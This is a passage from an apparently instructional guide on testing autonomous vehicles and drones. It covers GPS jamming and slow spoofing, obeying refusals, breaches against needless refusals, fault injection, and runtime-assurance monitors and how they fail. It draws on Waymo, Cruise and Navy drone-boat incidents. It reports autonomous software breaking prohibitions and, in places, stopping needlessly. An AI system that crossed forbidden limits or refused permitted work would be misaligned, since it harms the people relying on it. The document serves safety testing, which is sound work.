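The moment when jamming starts matters as much as its duration. The second site is 25 kilometres from the first. If the signal fails one kilometre after the first site and stays off, the invented aircraft arrives at the second with an error of 800 metres. If it fails one kilometre before the second site, the error on arrival is less than two metres. Jamming that starts nine kilometres after the first site is a more interesting test, because the error passes the 300-metre limit about 245 seconds later, when the aircraft is only 1.3 kilometres short of the second site. The aircraft should give up at that point.

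The software cannot observe its position error, so it has to calculate how large that error might be. If the accelerometer's maker promises only that the bias stays below 0.02 m/s², a cautious estimate of the error reaches 300 metres after 173 seconds, and the aircraft turns back more than a minute earlier than necessary. Testers should record both the true error and the software's estimate, because an aircraft can reach the right farm by luck when its error is 250 metres and its software reports 20.

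The same loss can be harmless in one phase of the mission and serious in another. A position error of 18 metres makes no difference in flight between two sites, but on landing it would put the aircraft beside a runway 30 metres wide. The team also has to test losses in combination, starting with inputs that can stand in for each other, such as satellite navigation and the camera. It then tests losing inputs that a single cause can remove together, such as the satellite signal and the radio link, which a jammer may block at the same time.

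The team should also test false signals that shift the reported position at different speeds. A simple check will catch a jump of two kilometres in a second, because the example aircraft flies only 60 metres in that time. A patient attacker would instead move the false position away from the true one with an acceleration of 0.01 m/s². This also produces an error of 450 metres after five minutes, and the software cannot distinguish it from an accelerometer bias. Software that continually corrects its accelerometers against the satellite signal may then apply a false correction. If the satellite signal later disappears, the aircraft must navigate using accelerometer readings that include this false correction. The team should therefore run a test in which a slow falsification is followed by a complete loss of signal, because testing each separately would not cover this case.

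### Jamming without a jammer

Testers can seldom simply switch on a jammer. Satellite signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a weak transmitter can drown them out over a wide area. An airliner at 10,000 metres is in line of sight of a ground transmitter up to about 400 kilometres away. American law forbids almost everyone to operate a jammer. The armed forces can jam satellite navigation at their test ranges, but they must coordinate this with the civil aviation authority, which warns pilots in advance. A counterfeit signal is even more dangerous to bystanders, because their receivers would give no warning of it.

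Engineers can instead disconnect the aircraft's antenna and feed an artificial signal into the receiver through a cable. Almost none of the signal escapes into the air, and they can repeat an attack exactly, including one that falsifies the signal slowly. However, some antennas suppress signals from a jammer's direction, and this test cannot show whether that protection works because the cable bypasses the antenna.

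In a shielded chamber, testers can transmit real jamming at the complete aircraft because the metal walls keep radio signals in and the lining absorbs reflections. But the aircraft is standing still indoors, so its accelerometers detect no flight motion and its camera records the chamber wall unless the team simulates those inputs too.

For a flight test, the team can add a command that makes the navigation software ignore the satellite receiver. The aircraft then has to cope with real wind, vibration and cloud, and nobody else loses a signal. The test doesn't need tracking radar, because the receiver still works and can record the aircraft's true position. The software can also add a false offset to the reported position. Both methods are simpler than a real attack, during which a receiver may alternate between no position, a bad one and a good one.

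The team can combine these methods to cover the gaps in each. It can jam the receiver in the chamber, record the irregular data that come out, and replay those data to the navigation software during a real flight. It can then make a few flights under real jamming at a military range to check whether the substitutes were realistic. Finally, the team has to confirm that nobody can trigger the test command in service.

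### Testing a refusal

In a test of a denied action, the aircraft has every input it needs, and the testers check whether it obeys a refusal.

The simplest case is a closed area, which may appear in the middle of a mission. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a rule for this case. Local emergency officials can send makers of driverless vehicles an electronic "do not enter" zone, which vehicles must leave or avoid. The company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes of receiving the message. A proper test needs one vehicle already inside the zone, one about to enter and one that has lost its data connection. The time limit suits cars better than aircraft, since the invented aircraft covers 7.2 kilometres in two minutes and could cross a small zone in that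 time.

The operator may also refuse approval or not answer. The team has already decided that the invented aircraft should treat 30 seconds without an answer as a refusal.

Revoked and conflicting orders are more complicated. If the operator gives an aircraft permission to enter closed airspace and withdraws it ten seconds later, a delayed link may deliver the withdrawal first. The aircraft will then fly in unless it compares when the operator sent each message. The testers should deliver the messages in both sequences. If two people can give orders, the team must also decide before the run whose order takes precedence.

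Suppose the invented aircraft has permission to cross the closed airspace until 14:00, and a headwind delays it until 14:01. Its permission has expired, so it has to ask again, even though nobody has told it to stay out. Software can also wrongly drop a prohibition that is still in force. One of Waymo's driverless taxis did this in May 2026, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the company's recall filing. The car correctly stopped when a police officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the software did not maintain the order. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

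This crash combined a denied resource with a denied action. The car would have passed a test in which the officer stayed in full view. A better test would hide the officer for one second, five seconds and 30 seconds, and check that the car waits each time.

### Making the forbidden action useful

To test whether a system obeys a refusal, testers have to create a scenario in which the forbidden action would be useful. If closed airspace is nowhere near the aircraft's route, the aircraft will stay out of it whether or not the software accounts for the closure. Testers therefore have to put the closure where crossing it would help.

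On the flight home from the third site, the direct route is 90 kilometres long and crosses closed airspace, while the permitted route is 102 kilometres, so cutting across would save three minutes and 20 seconds in still air. The team should fly the mission twice, once with the airspace closed and once with it open. If the aircraft takes the longer route both times, the closed run is not evidence that it obeyed the closure. The aircraft should also start with enough fuel for the longer route. Otherwise, every choice is dangerous and the run becomes an emergency test, which needs a different criterion.

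The direction of approach matters too. Flying straight at the border with a tailwind tests whether the aircraft turns early enough. On a path almost parallel to the border, a position error of 50 metres could mean the aircraft is inside while its software reports it outside. A straight route between two points in open airspace can also cut across a closed corner. If the closure begins when the aircraft is already inside, the team has to specify which way it should leave.

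An aircraft that is refused entry to an area must keep out and also choose what to do instead. It can wait, but circling uses fuel. It can ask for permission, but software that repeats the request every ten seconds until a tired operator agrees effectively bypasses the refusal. Usually the aircraft should replan and take the longer route.

The hardest case to score is one in which the system is denied an action and achieves the same result another way. Suppose the operator refuses to let the aircraft fly over the second site, and it photographs the site from outside the border instead. If the operator refused because a rescue helicopter was working there, this is an excellent solution. If the refusal was meant to protect the privacy of people on the ground, the aircraft has done what the operator wanted to prevent. The flight path is the same in both cases, so the scenario must state why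 the operator refused as well as where the refusal applies, and the aircraft must receive both pieces of information.

### Breaches and needless refusals

A test team has to count both breaches, where the system does something forbidden, and needless refusals, where it fails to do something allowed and useful, such as taking a direct route through open airspace. An aircraft that never takes off commits no breaches, so a breach count means little without a count of needless refusals.

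Suppose the invented aircraft has permission to enter closed airspace, but its radio link fails at a random moment in the last 60 seconds before it reaches the border. The operator may have withdrawn permission after the link failed. The designers must choose how long the aircraft may go without contact and still rely on the old permission. The team simulates 100 flights in which the operator has withdrawn permission and 100 in which it still holds. The average results are as follows.

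| Longest silence accepted | Breaches in 100 runs with permission withdrawn | Needless refusals in 100 runs with permission in force |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 25 | 75 |
| 30 seconds | 50 | 50 |
| 45 seconds | 75 | 25 |

Changing the limit reduces one error only by increasing the other, because the aircraft cannot infer the operator's decision from the length of the silence. Better information can reduce both errors. If a second radio delivers the current answer in half the runs, every figure in the table falls by half.

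The test report should also keep the two rates separate. If the operator withdrew permission in only one of every 50 such failures in service, an aircraft that always flies in would make the right choice 98% of the time but ignore every withdrawal.

If breaches are more dangerous than needless refusals, the designers can set a strict limit on breaches and then look for the software that meets it with the fewest needless refusals. This is sensible for closed airspace, where a breach could cause a collision and a refusal causes a delay of about three minutes. But refusing can be dangerous too. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes how driverless vehicles stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions during a major power cut in San Francisco in 2025. A car stopped in a junction can block other traffic, including ambulances.

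Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, attributes this to a feature designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The cars moved when their software classified them as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature already existed, but the problem began in August 2025, when a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so the software more often classified them as being in the way. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no crashes.

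A change to one part of the software had shifted the balance between the two errors in another part. Retesting only the changed part could easily have missed this, so the team needs to rerun its refusal tests after every release.

In November 2025 Waymo installed an update that made its cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. But on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up pupils, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the update. One possible explanation is that the new priority helps only when the car has recognised the flashing lights that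 signal it to stop.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the order. Three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November. After the order, Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other cities.

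In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, called driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. He added that this had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective action. The order therefore concerns a particular kind of breach, which Waymo's low overall crash rate does not rule out.

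According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

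These causes need different tests. To test recognition, a team can close one lane and leave the other clear, so the car has little reason to enter the closed lane. To test priorities, the team can mark the closure clearly enough for the car to detect it, then put debris or a slow lorry in the open lane. The car then has a reason to use the closed lane, just as the invented aircraft has a reason to take the direct route home. Passing the recognition test but failing the priorities test suggests that the car detected the cones and drove between them anyway. The team should confirm this in the recorded data, because a brief failure to detect the cones could cause the same movement.

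Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passenger rides resumed gradually from late July.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo had already limited its cars' operating area on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, and had to add further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

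There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. These counts are not enough to tell how much the repair reduced the breach rate, because the rate also depends on how many closures the cars met, including those they handled correctly. Waymo has not published that number. The fleet had also grown by the autumn, and the spring total includes a period of restricted freeway driving. The autumn entries do prove that the repair left a serious problem.

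The entries were also far from independent. Fifteen of the 24 came from three days when several cars with the same software made the same kind of mistake. For a tester, seven cars driving through one row of cones is closer to one failed scenario than to seven. Similarly, a thousand correct passes of the same closure would be little evidence of how the cars would handle a closure with a different layout.

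The incident with the Highway Patrol involved a different kind of denied action. Officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, slowing traffic so that someone could clear debris. The prohibition came from the position and movement of the patrol cars, and there was no fixed closed area for a map to show. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of the car edging towards an opening, hesitating, and rejoining the queue after officers closed the gap. Police1 reports that the Highway Patrol told NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their vehicles to block it.

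The car stayed behind the patrol cars and hit nobody, but a tester should still record a breach because the officers prevented it from passing. In a repeat on a test track, the stand-in patrol cars should leave the gap open to show whether the car would go through. To check for the opposite fault, needless refusal, testers can park a patrol car on the shoulder with its lights flashing and traffic allowed to pass. A car that stops in the road behind it is avoiding police lights regardless of what the officers want.

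Tests should also continue after a breach, because the danger depends on what the car does next. The spring recall covered cars that drove "at speed" inside construction zones. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described such a ride in May. He remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. A car that enters a closed lane at 30 kilometres per hour and stops at the first safe place has a much less serious failure than one that accelerates past workers. Testers should therefore record the car's speed, how close it came to people and how long it stayed in the closed area.

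Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, this time for 4,488 vehicles, and had no permanent repair by the end of the month. It has temporarily stopped the cars from driving on freeways without a person at the wheel. This prevents breaches on freeways, but it also rules out driverless trips on freeways that are open. It is a reasonable temporary measure when workers are at risk, and its main drawback is longer journeys.

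*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to return to the state's freeways, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating envelope. Waymo could start by rebuilding the known entries on a test track and varying the spacing of the cones, the hazard in the open lane and the behaviour of the car in front, which might itself drive into the closure. Each closed layout needs an open counterpart, such as cones along the shoulder beside an open lane. Without these, a car that brakes hard at every cone would appear to have solved the problem, even though its braking could cause a rear-end collision.

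## Testing recovery after a fault or a lost link

Many machines respond to a fault by stopping, which can itself be dangerous. A recovery test therefore has to continue after the system detects the fault, until the system has either resumed the mission or ended it safely.

### Five stages of recovery

Suppose the invented survey aircraft is flying to the second site when dirt blocks its airspeed sensor's tube, and the reading sticks at 60 metres per second. The software uses airspeed to estimate the wind and to avoid flying too slowly to stay up. Its recovery from the fault has five stages, and each needs its own measure.

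| Stage | What the invented aircraft has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find that the reading no longer changes with engine power | Time from fault to alarm; missed faults; false alarms in runs without a fault |
| Diagnosis | Distinguish a stuck sensor from a change in the wind | Share of faults traced to the right cause |
| Switch to a fallback | Ignore the sensor and hold a known safe engine power and nose angle | Time until the fallback has control; largest change in height during the switch |
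| Safe state | Circle over open ground | Time to reach it; smallest safety margin on the way; how long the aircraft can stay there |
| Resumption or abort | Go home if it can't restore the reading | Wrong resumptions and needless aborts, counted separately |

A single time for the whole recovery would hide trade-offs between the stages. If the software raises an alarm after airspeed and engine power disagree for one second, ordinary gusts may set it off, but if it waits ten seconds, the aircraft flies 600 metres on a false reading. An average can also hide slow recoveries. If 95 recoveries take three seconds each and five take a minute each, the average is just under six seconds, but the aircraft flies 3.6 kilometres before it recovers in each of the five slow runs.

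The stages don't always happen in this order. If the engine stops, the aircraft has to lower its nose at once to keep its speed, and can diagnose the fault while it glides. The team should specify which faults require an immediate fallback, and check that a slow diagnosis does not delay the fallback.

### Fault injection

Components rarely fail on their own during a test, so testers cause faults deliberately, which is called fault injection. They can introduce a fault in a simulator, alter data inside the real flight computer, or tape over the airspeed tube on the ground. DoD recommends building a test interface into the system that lets testers change sensor readings, introduce software faults and override the control software. The interface also needs an emergency stop and secure access, because anyone who gained access to it during a mission could bring the aircraft down.

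Where the tester inserts a fault determines which stages of recovery the test covers. If the tester sets a software flag that means "airspeed sensor failed", the invented aircraft switches to its fallback in half a second and appears to pass. But the flag bypasses detection and diagnosis, which are often the hardest stages. To test all five stages, the tester has to corrupt the reading itself, for example by holding it at 60 metres per second in one run and letting it drift slowly downwards in another.

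Failure path testing helps the team choose which faults to inject. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or another unwanted outcome. In the invented aircraft, one path begins when the image software fails to release memory after each picture. The flight computer then slows down, route updates arrive late, and the aircraft turns too late at the edge of its permitted area. The team can start the test at any step, by filling the memory, slowing the computer or delaying the updates, to find where the software should have stopped the sequence.

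DoD suggests that testers start with conditions such as invalid inputs, slow networks, crashed programs and two processes acting on the same data simultaneously. It advises them to check the error messages, logs and retries, and to see whether the system loses its functions gradually or all at once. It also advises them to automate these tests and repeat them after every code change.

A comparison run with the same starting conditions but no fault shows which effects the fault caused. Some faults take longer to appear than the test lasts. If the image software takes 90 minutes to fill the memory, a full 53-minute mission ends without trouble, and the failure appears only when the crew flies a second mission without restarting the computer. Some runs should therefore cover a whole working day.

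DoD cautions that injected faults may not be as complex as real ones. As with simulated jamming, the team therefore needs to compare them with a few real cases, such as a loose connector on the actual aircraft.

### Second faults, brief losses and old data

A system that can recover from any one fault may still fail when a second occurs during the recovery. The first recovery can even cause the second fault. When the invented aircraft restarts a frozen camera, the surge of current might briefly lower the voltage and reset the radio. The first fault may also have used up the spare part needed to recover from the second.

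Testing pairs of faults is manageable in a simulator. Twelve kinds of fault make 144 ordered pairs, counting repeats of the same fault. Running each pair with the second fault arriving in each of the five stages takes 720 runs, or 12 hours at one minute per run. Few of these runs need a whole mission, so the team can use short episodes that start just before the first fault.

A rule that works for one long loss can fail when the link drops briefly and repeatedly. The invented aircraft turns for home after 60 seconds of radio silence. If the link fails for 50 seconds, works for one second and fails again, the timer restarts each time and the aircraft never turns back, although the operator has contact only about 2% of the time. Adding up the silence over the last few minutes would detect this pattern. The limit of one camera restart has a similar weakness. If the software resets its count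 after each successful restart, it can keep restarting a camera that freezes every four minutes.

Restarts create a different problem because the software may resume with outdated information. Suppose the flight computer saves its data every 30 seconds and takes eight seconds to restart. The saved position may then be 38 seconds old, and the aircraft may be nearly 2.3 kilometres away from it. The saved data may also show that the aircraft has permission to enter closed airspace when the operator withdrew that permission just before the software crashed, or omit a picture that the aircraft has already taken.

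To test recovery from a restart, the team cuts the computer's power just after an order arrives and before the next save. The aircraft should treat its saved position and permission as unconfirmed until it receives fresh information. The team should repeat the test with the clock set wrong, because a computer that restarts with yesterday's date cannot determine whether a permission has expired.

### Safe states that were dangerous

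On 10 August 2024, a motorboat hit a small uncrewed research boat that was holding its position on Lake Erie. The research boat belonged to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency. According to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), the boat's software brought it back whenever it drifted outside a circle with a radius of 150 feet (about 46 metres). Holding position is a common fallback after a fault, though this boat was doing so deliberately and had not suffered one.

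The hold mode seems to have worked, but the location made holding there dangerous. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes a research boat that stood one foot above the surface in three-foot waves, in an area where larger recreational boats regularly passed at speed. Its cameras were off, and its pilot was working from home. The operator of the motorboat that collided with it suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he could not easily have seen the research boat and that NOAA had not monitored it adequately.

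This boat would have passed a test that measured only its distance from the chosen position. The board recommended that NOAA also test whether the people operating other vessels in the area can detect its boats. Likewise, circling over open ground is a poor safe state for the invented aircraft if other aircraft that cannot detect it use the same airspace.

Automatic stopping caused a similar hazard in a US Navy exercise in May 2025. A Wall Street Journal investigation, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes an attempt to launch 30 drone boats that used software from the defence company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews towed boats ashore until nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than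 a dozen boats idled.

The idling appears to have been a fail-safe that worked as designed on each boat but made the group hazardous. A single boat tested in empty water might well have passed. One problem in the boats' shared software could stop many of them at once, and the exercise then needed enough crews and towing boats to clear them. Testers should therefore inject the same fault into the whole group and measure how long it takes to regain control of the last boat.

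Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril described the reported failures as a tiny fraction of its thousands of tests. Anduril is right that tests are supposed to reveal failures, but before a team puts other vessels nearby, it should know what its boats do when they reject a command.

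Two accidents followed off California that summer. The first was on 23 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated and the support boat capsized. The support boat's captain went into the water and was rescued.

The second accident happened in July, according to Reuters in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (Dawn, 2025). One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, another hit its side and jumped over its deck. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

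The role of the fail-safes in these two accidents is unclear. The July boat may have stopped because of a protective rule or because its software failed, and no public account explains why the moving boat neither avoided it nor stopped. Why the moving boat hit it is at least as important to testers, since any exercise with many boats will eventually include a stationary one. The June accident happened during towing, which test plans can easily omit. A boat under tow needs a safe state in which no software command can start the engine, such as a physical switch that disconnects it, and testers should send start commands to check that the engine stays off.

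The Navy kept using the boats, and in July 2026 it held its first live-fire training exercise with BlackSea's GARC, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Anduril and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai demonstrated an autonomous ship to the Navy near Long Beach in 2026. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the trial lasted about three and a half hours and included emergency responses to system failures. The companies' statement is weak evidence about recovery, because a planned demonstration of that length can include only a few faults and everyone involved knows when to expect them.

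### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car moved after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in the next lane and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and ran over her.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what one of its cars did after hitting a woman. The car detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, and 0.05 seconds later it began pulling over with her underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. At 5.8 seconds the software detected a slipping wheel and started to slow the car, which stopped at 8.8 seconds. It had dragged her about six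 metres, and might have continued for up to 30 if the software had not detected the wheel slip.

Detection therefore worked, but the wrong diagnosis led to the wrong fallback. A second fallback, triggered by the slipping wheel, then limited the harm without identifying its cause. The car was trying to reach a stopped condition that the car industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but it was already in a better state before it started to pull over. Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is less than the name implies.

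The investigators identified no failed hardware or software, so tests that only disabled components would probably have missed this problem. To find it, testers would have had to place a dummy under a car after a simulated impact and check that the car stayed still. The post-collision software existed only for rare and confusing events, so its tests should have included many of them, even though some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through a collision like this one.

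Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would take about 15 weeks to drive 10 million miles and nearly three years to drive 100 million, so random driving would be a very slow way to find the fault. Cruise changed the collision software and reported that a car with the update would have remained stationary.

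Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after it detects a collision. He suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move away quickly. That criticism had some basis, and a car stopped on a railway crossing may have to move at once. But when the software can't locate a person it may have hit, waiting is worth a few seconds of blocked traffic. The team should test collisions in which the car must stay still and others in which staying still is dangerous.

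The crash also shows why recordings have to cover the whole recovery. The first two videos the car sent to remote staff showed the impact but not the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise staff had the full video by then, so the short clips do not excuse the omission. But a test team that saved only the seconds around each injected fault could innocently mistake a dangerous recovery for a successful stop.

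### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance adds a simpler system that can take control during flight, to limit the harm if the main software makes a bad decision. An ASTM standard for uncrewed aircraft contrasts it with design-time assurance, in which engineers assess before flight how each component's failure would affect safety. That assessment is difficult for a function that learned from data or gives varying results.

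A monitor repeatedly measures how close the aircraft is to a safety limit. A switching rule determines when control passes from the autonomy to a fallback controller and when it may return. The fallback controller carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as turning away from the border and circling. DoD calls this arrangement a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response.

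Each part can fail separately. The monitor may react to a wrong position, the rule may switch too late, or the fallback may turn the aircraft towards a hill. The team can test all three by replacing the autonomy with a program that steers for the limit from many directions. The team should also freeze the monitor during a run, because a monitor that fails silently leaves the aircraft unprotected while everyone assumes the monitor is working.

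### How far from the border the monitor must act

The switching rule has to leave the fallback enough room. Suppose the invented aircraft flies straight at the border of its permitted area at 60 metres per second. The monitor and controls take 0.8 seconds to respond, and the fallback then turns in a 45-degree bank. In still air, the distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (g × tan 45°),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The delay uses 48 metres and the turn has a radius of 367 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 415 metres from the border.

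A tailwind of 20 metres per second raises the ground speed to 80, so the aircraft covers 64 metres during the delay. A 90-degree turn takes 9.6 seconds, and the wind carries the aircraft 192 metres in that time. Adding the 367-metre turn radius gives 623 metres. The aircraft needs slightly more than this because after 90 degrees it is pointing along the border and the wind is still pushing it closer. It stops approaching after turning about 109 degrees, when its own motion away from the border cancels the wind, and by then it has moved 644 metres towards the border.

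| Tailwind | Distance needed | Result if the monitor acts at 450 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 415 m | Stays inside by 35 m |
| 12 m/s, the edge of the operating envelope | 547 m | Crosses by 97 m |
| 20 m/s | 644 m | Crosses by 194 m |

A fallback that passes every test in still air can fail in winds within the operating envelope. The team should also test it in winds beyond the envelope, where the autonomy is more likely to make mistakes and the fallback is more likely to be needed.

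The true distance is even longer, because these figures assume that the aircraft reaches full bank as soon as the delay ends. If it takes two seconds to roll into the turn, it needs nearly 70 metres more in still air, and the team has to add a position error of 50 metres to that. The team should measure the response time and the turn on the real aircraft instead of relying on the designer's values.

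A fixed trigger distance long enough for the strongest wind would be simple to check, but it would interrupt harmless flights near the border on calm days. A monitor that recalculates the distance from the current ground speed would interrupt fewer of these flights, but it needs a reliable ground speed, which the invented aircraft gets from its satellite receiver.

### Does a monitor reduce the evidence needed?

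DoD argues that an autonomous system can be certified on weaker evidence if it has a validated monitor. Testers can then concentrate on showing that the autonomy stays within defined risk tolerances, because the monitor intervenes when it exceeds them.

Suppose the example aircraft's autonomy heads for the border on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails to stop one such approach in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft crosses the border on one flight in a million. Confirming the two one-in-1,000 rates separately takes far fewer runs than confirming the one-in-a-million rate by testing the whole aircraft. The monitor is also simpler than the autonomy, so it is easier to check thoroughly.

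The argument holds when the danger has a measurable limit, the monitor gets correct information in time, and the fallback can reach a safe state from every point where it might take over. A border in open, flat country meets these conditions fairly well, but even there the argument applies only to crossing the border. The monitor cannot detect that the aircraft has photographed the wrong farm, so the team needs as much evidence about the mission as before. DoD also acknowledges that a monitor needs its own verification, uses computing power, and can be hard to design when its limits depend on many conditions at once.

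The most basic way the argument can fail is if the limit is wrong. A monitor may act at 450 metres in every one of thousands of tests, and the aircraft will still cross the border in a strong tailwind. Testers need separate tests of where the aircraft ends up, because confirming that the monitor obeys its limit doesn't show whether the limit is right. Limits can also be too narrow in scope. The XQ-58A's limiting software checked each command separately and could not block dangerous combinations.

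If the monitor and the autonomy share a sensor, their failures are not independent. Suppose false satellite signals cause one in 100 border approaches by misleading the autonomy. A monitor that uses the same receiver will miss all of those approaches, and the aircraft will cross the border on about 1.1 flights in 100,000, which is 11 times the estimate that assumed independence. A second receiver of the same type would not help, because the same signal would mislead both. The team should corrupt each shared input in turn and check whether the monitor still detects the approach.

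In other cases the monitor acts on time but has no safe state within reach. A fuel monitor that takes over when ten minutes of fuel remain is useless if the nearest runway is 25 minutes away. The fallback may also stay within one limit by breaking another, for example by turning away from the border towards a ridge. Testers should start the fallback at many points along the route, including the worst ones, and check whether the aircraft reaches safety from each. If it cannot reach safety from some points, the autonomy must keep the aircraft away from them, and the team needs strong evidence that it does.

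Overriding the autonomy too often can also ruin the mission while keeping the aircraft safe. If the monitor sends 30 of 100 flights home early, the aircraft may never cross a border, but it will be of little use for surveying. Frequent overrides also weaken the safety argument. If the autonomy heads for the border ten times per flight, a monitor that misses one approach in 1,000 will let the aircraft cross on about one flight in 100.

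The team should record every override by the monitor and repeat the run in simulation with the monitor switched off. If the aircraft would have stayed inside the border anyway, the override was unnecessary and the monitor's limit may be too cautious. If most of the overrides were necessary, the autonomy needs more work, and the team should not test it less because a monitor is present.

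## What simulation can and cannot establish

Only a simulator lets the team repeat the same approach to the border in exactly the same wind, first with the monitor on and then with it off. But a simulator calculates how an aircraft would fly, and some errors in that calculation remain no matter how many runs the team makes.

### Five kinds of simulation

Simulators differ in how much of the real system they contain. Those further down this table use real parts in place of more of the modelled ones, and their runs are generally more realistic, slower and more expensive.

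| Kind | What is real | A question it can answer about the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | Often only the decision software | Which combinations of wind, fuel and jamming lead to a late return? |
| Real software on its own processor | The software and the flight computer | Does it find a new route quickly enough? |
| Real hardware in the loop | Also the radio, sensors and control motors | Does restarting the camera reset the radio? |
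| People in simulators | The operator and the operator's screen | Does the operator notice a request and answer within 30 seconds? |
| Real vehicle, simulated opponents | The aircraft, the weather and the operator | Does the aircraft turn away from simulated traffic on a collision course? |

The main advantage of the first kind is speed. If one computer simulates the 53-minute mission in a minute, 1,000 computers can simulate 1.44 million missions a day. However, running faster than real time can change the behaviour under test. Suppose the invented aircraft's route planner keeps improving a route until its time runs out. In an accelerated run on the same processor, it would get one fifty-third of its usual computing time and choose worse routes. If the simulator instead pauses until the planner finishes, the test hides any delay, even if the planner would need two seconds in flight, while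 the aircraft travels 120 metres. DoD warns that accelerated runs may lose realism and value for this reason, and recommends bench tests to check whether the system makes decisions on time.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing reveals mistakes in the interfaces between components. If the real airspeed sensor outputs knots and the flight software treats the value as metres per second, a simulator with its own sensor model may never show the problem, because one engineer wrote both the model and the software to use the same units.

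Testers can fly a real aircraft against simulated traffic in head-on encounters that nobody would allow between two real aircraft. But data about the simulated traffic usually goes straight to the software, bypassing the camera. A pass then shows that the aircraft avoids traffic it knows about, and the team still has to test whether it can detect traffic.

The detail a simulation needs depends on the behaviour being tested. DoD advises teams to decide which behaviours they want to evaluate, start with simple models and refine them where necessary. The team needs a good wind model to study fuel use and the farm buildings to study whether the software photographs the right farm, and it can leave each out of the other study. DoD also recommends simulators that the government owns, so that the developer's goals don't influence the results.

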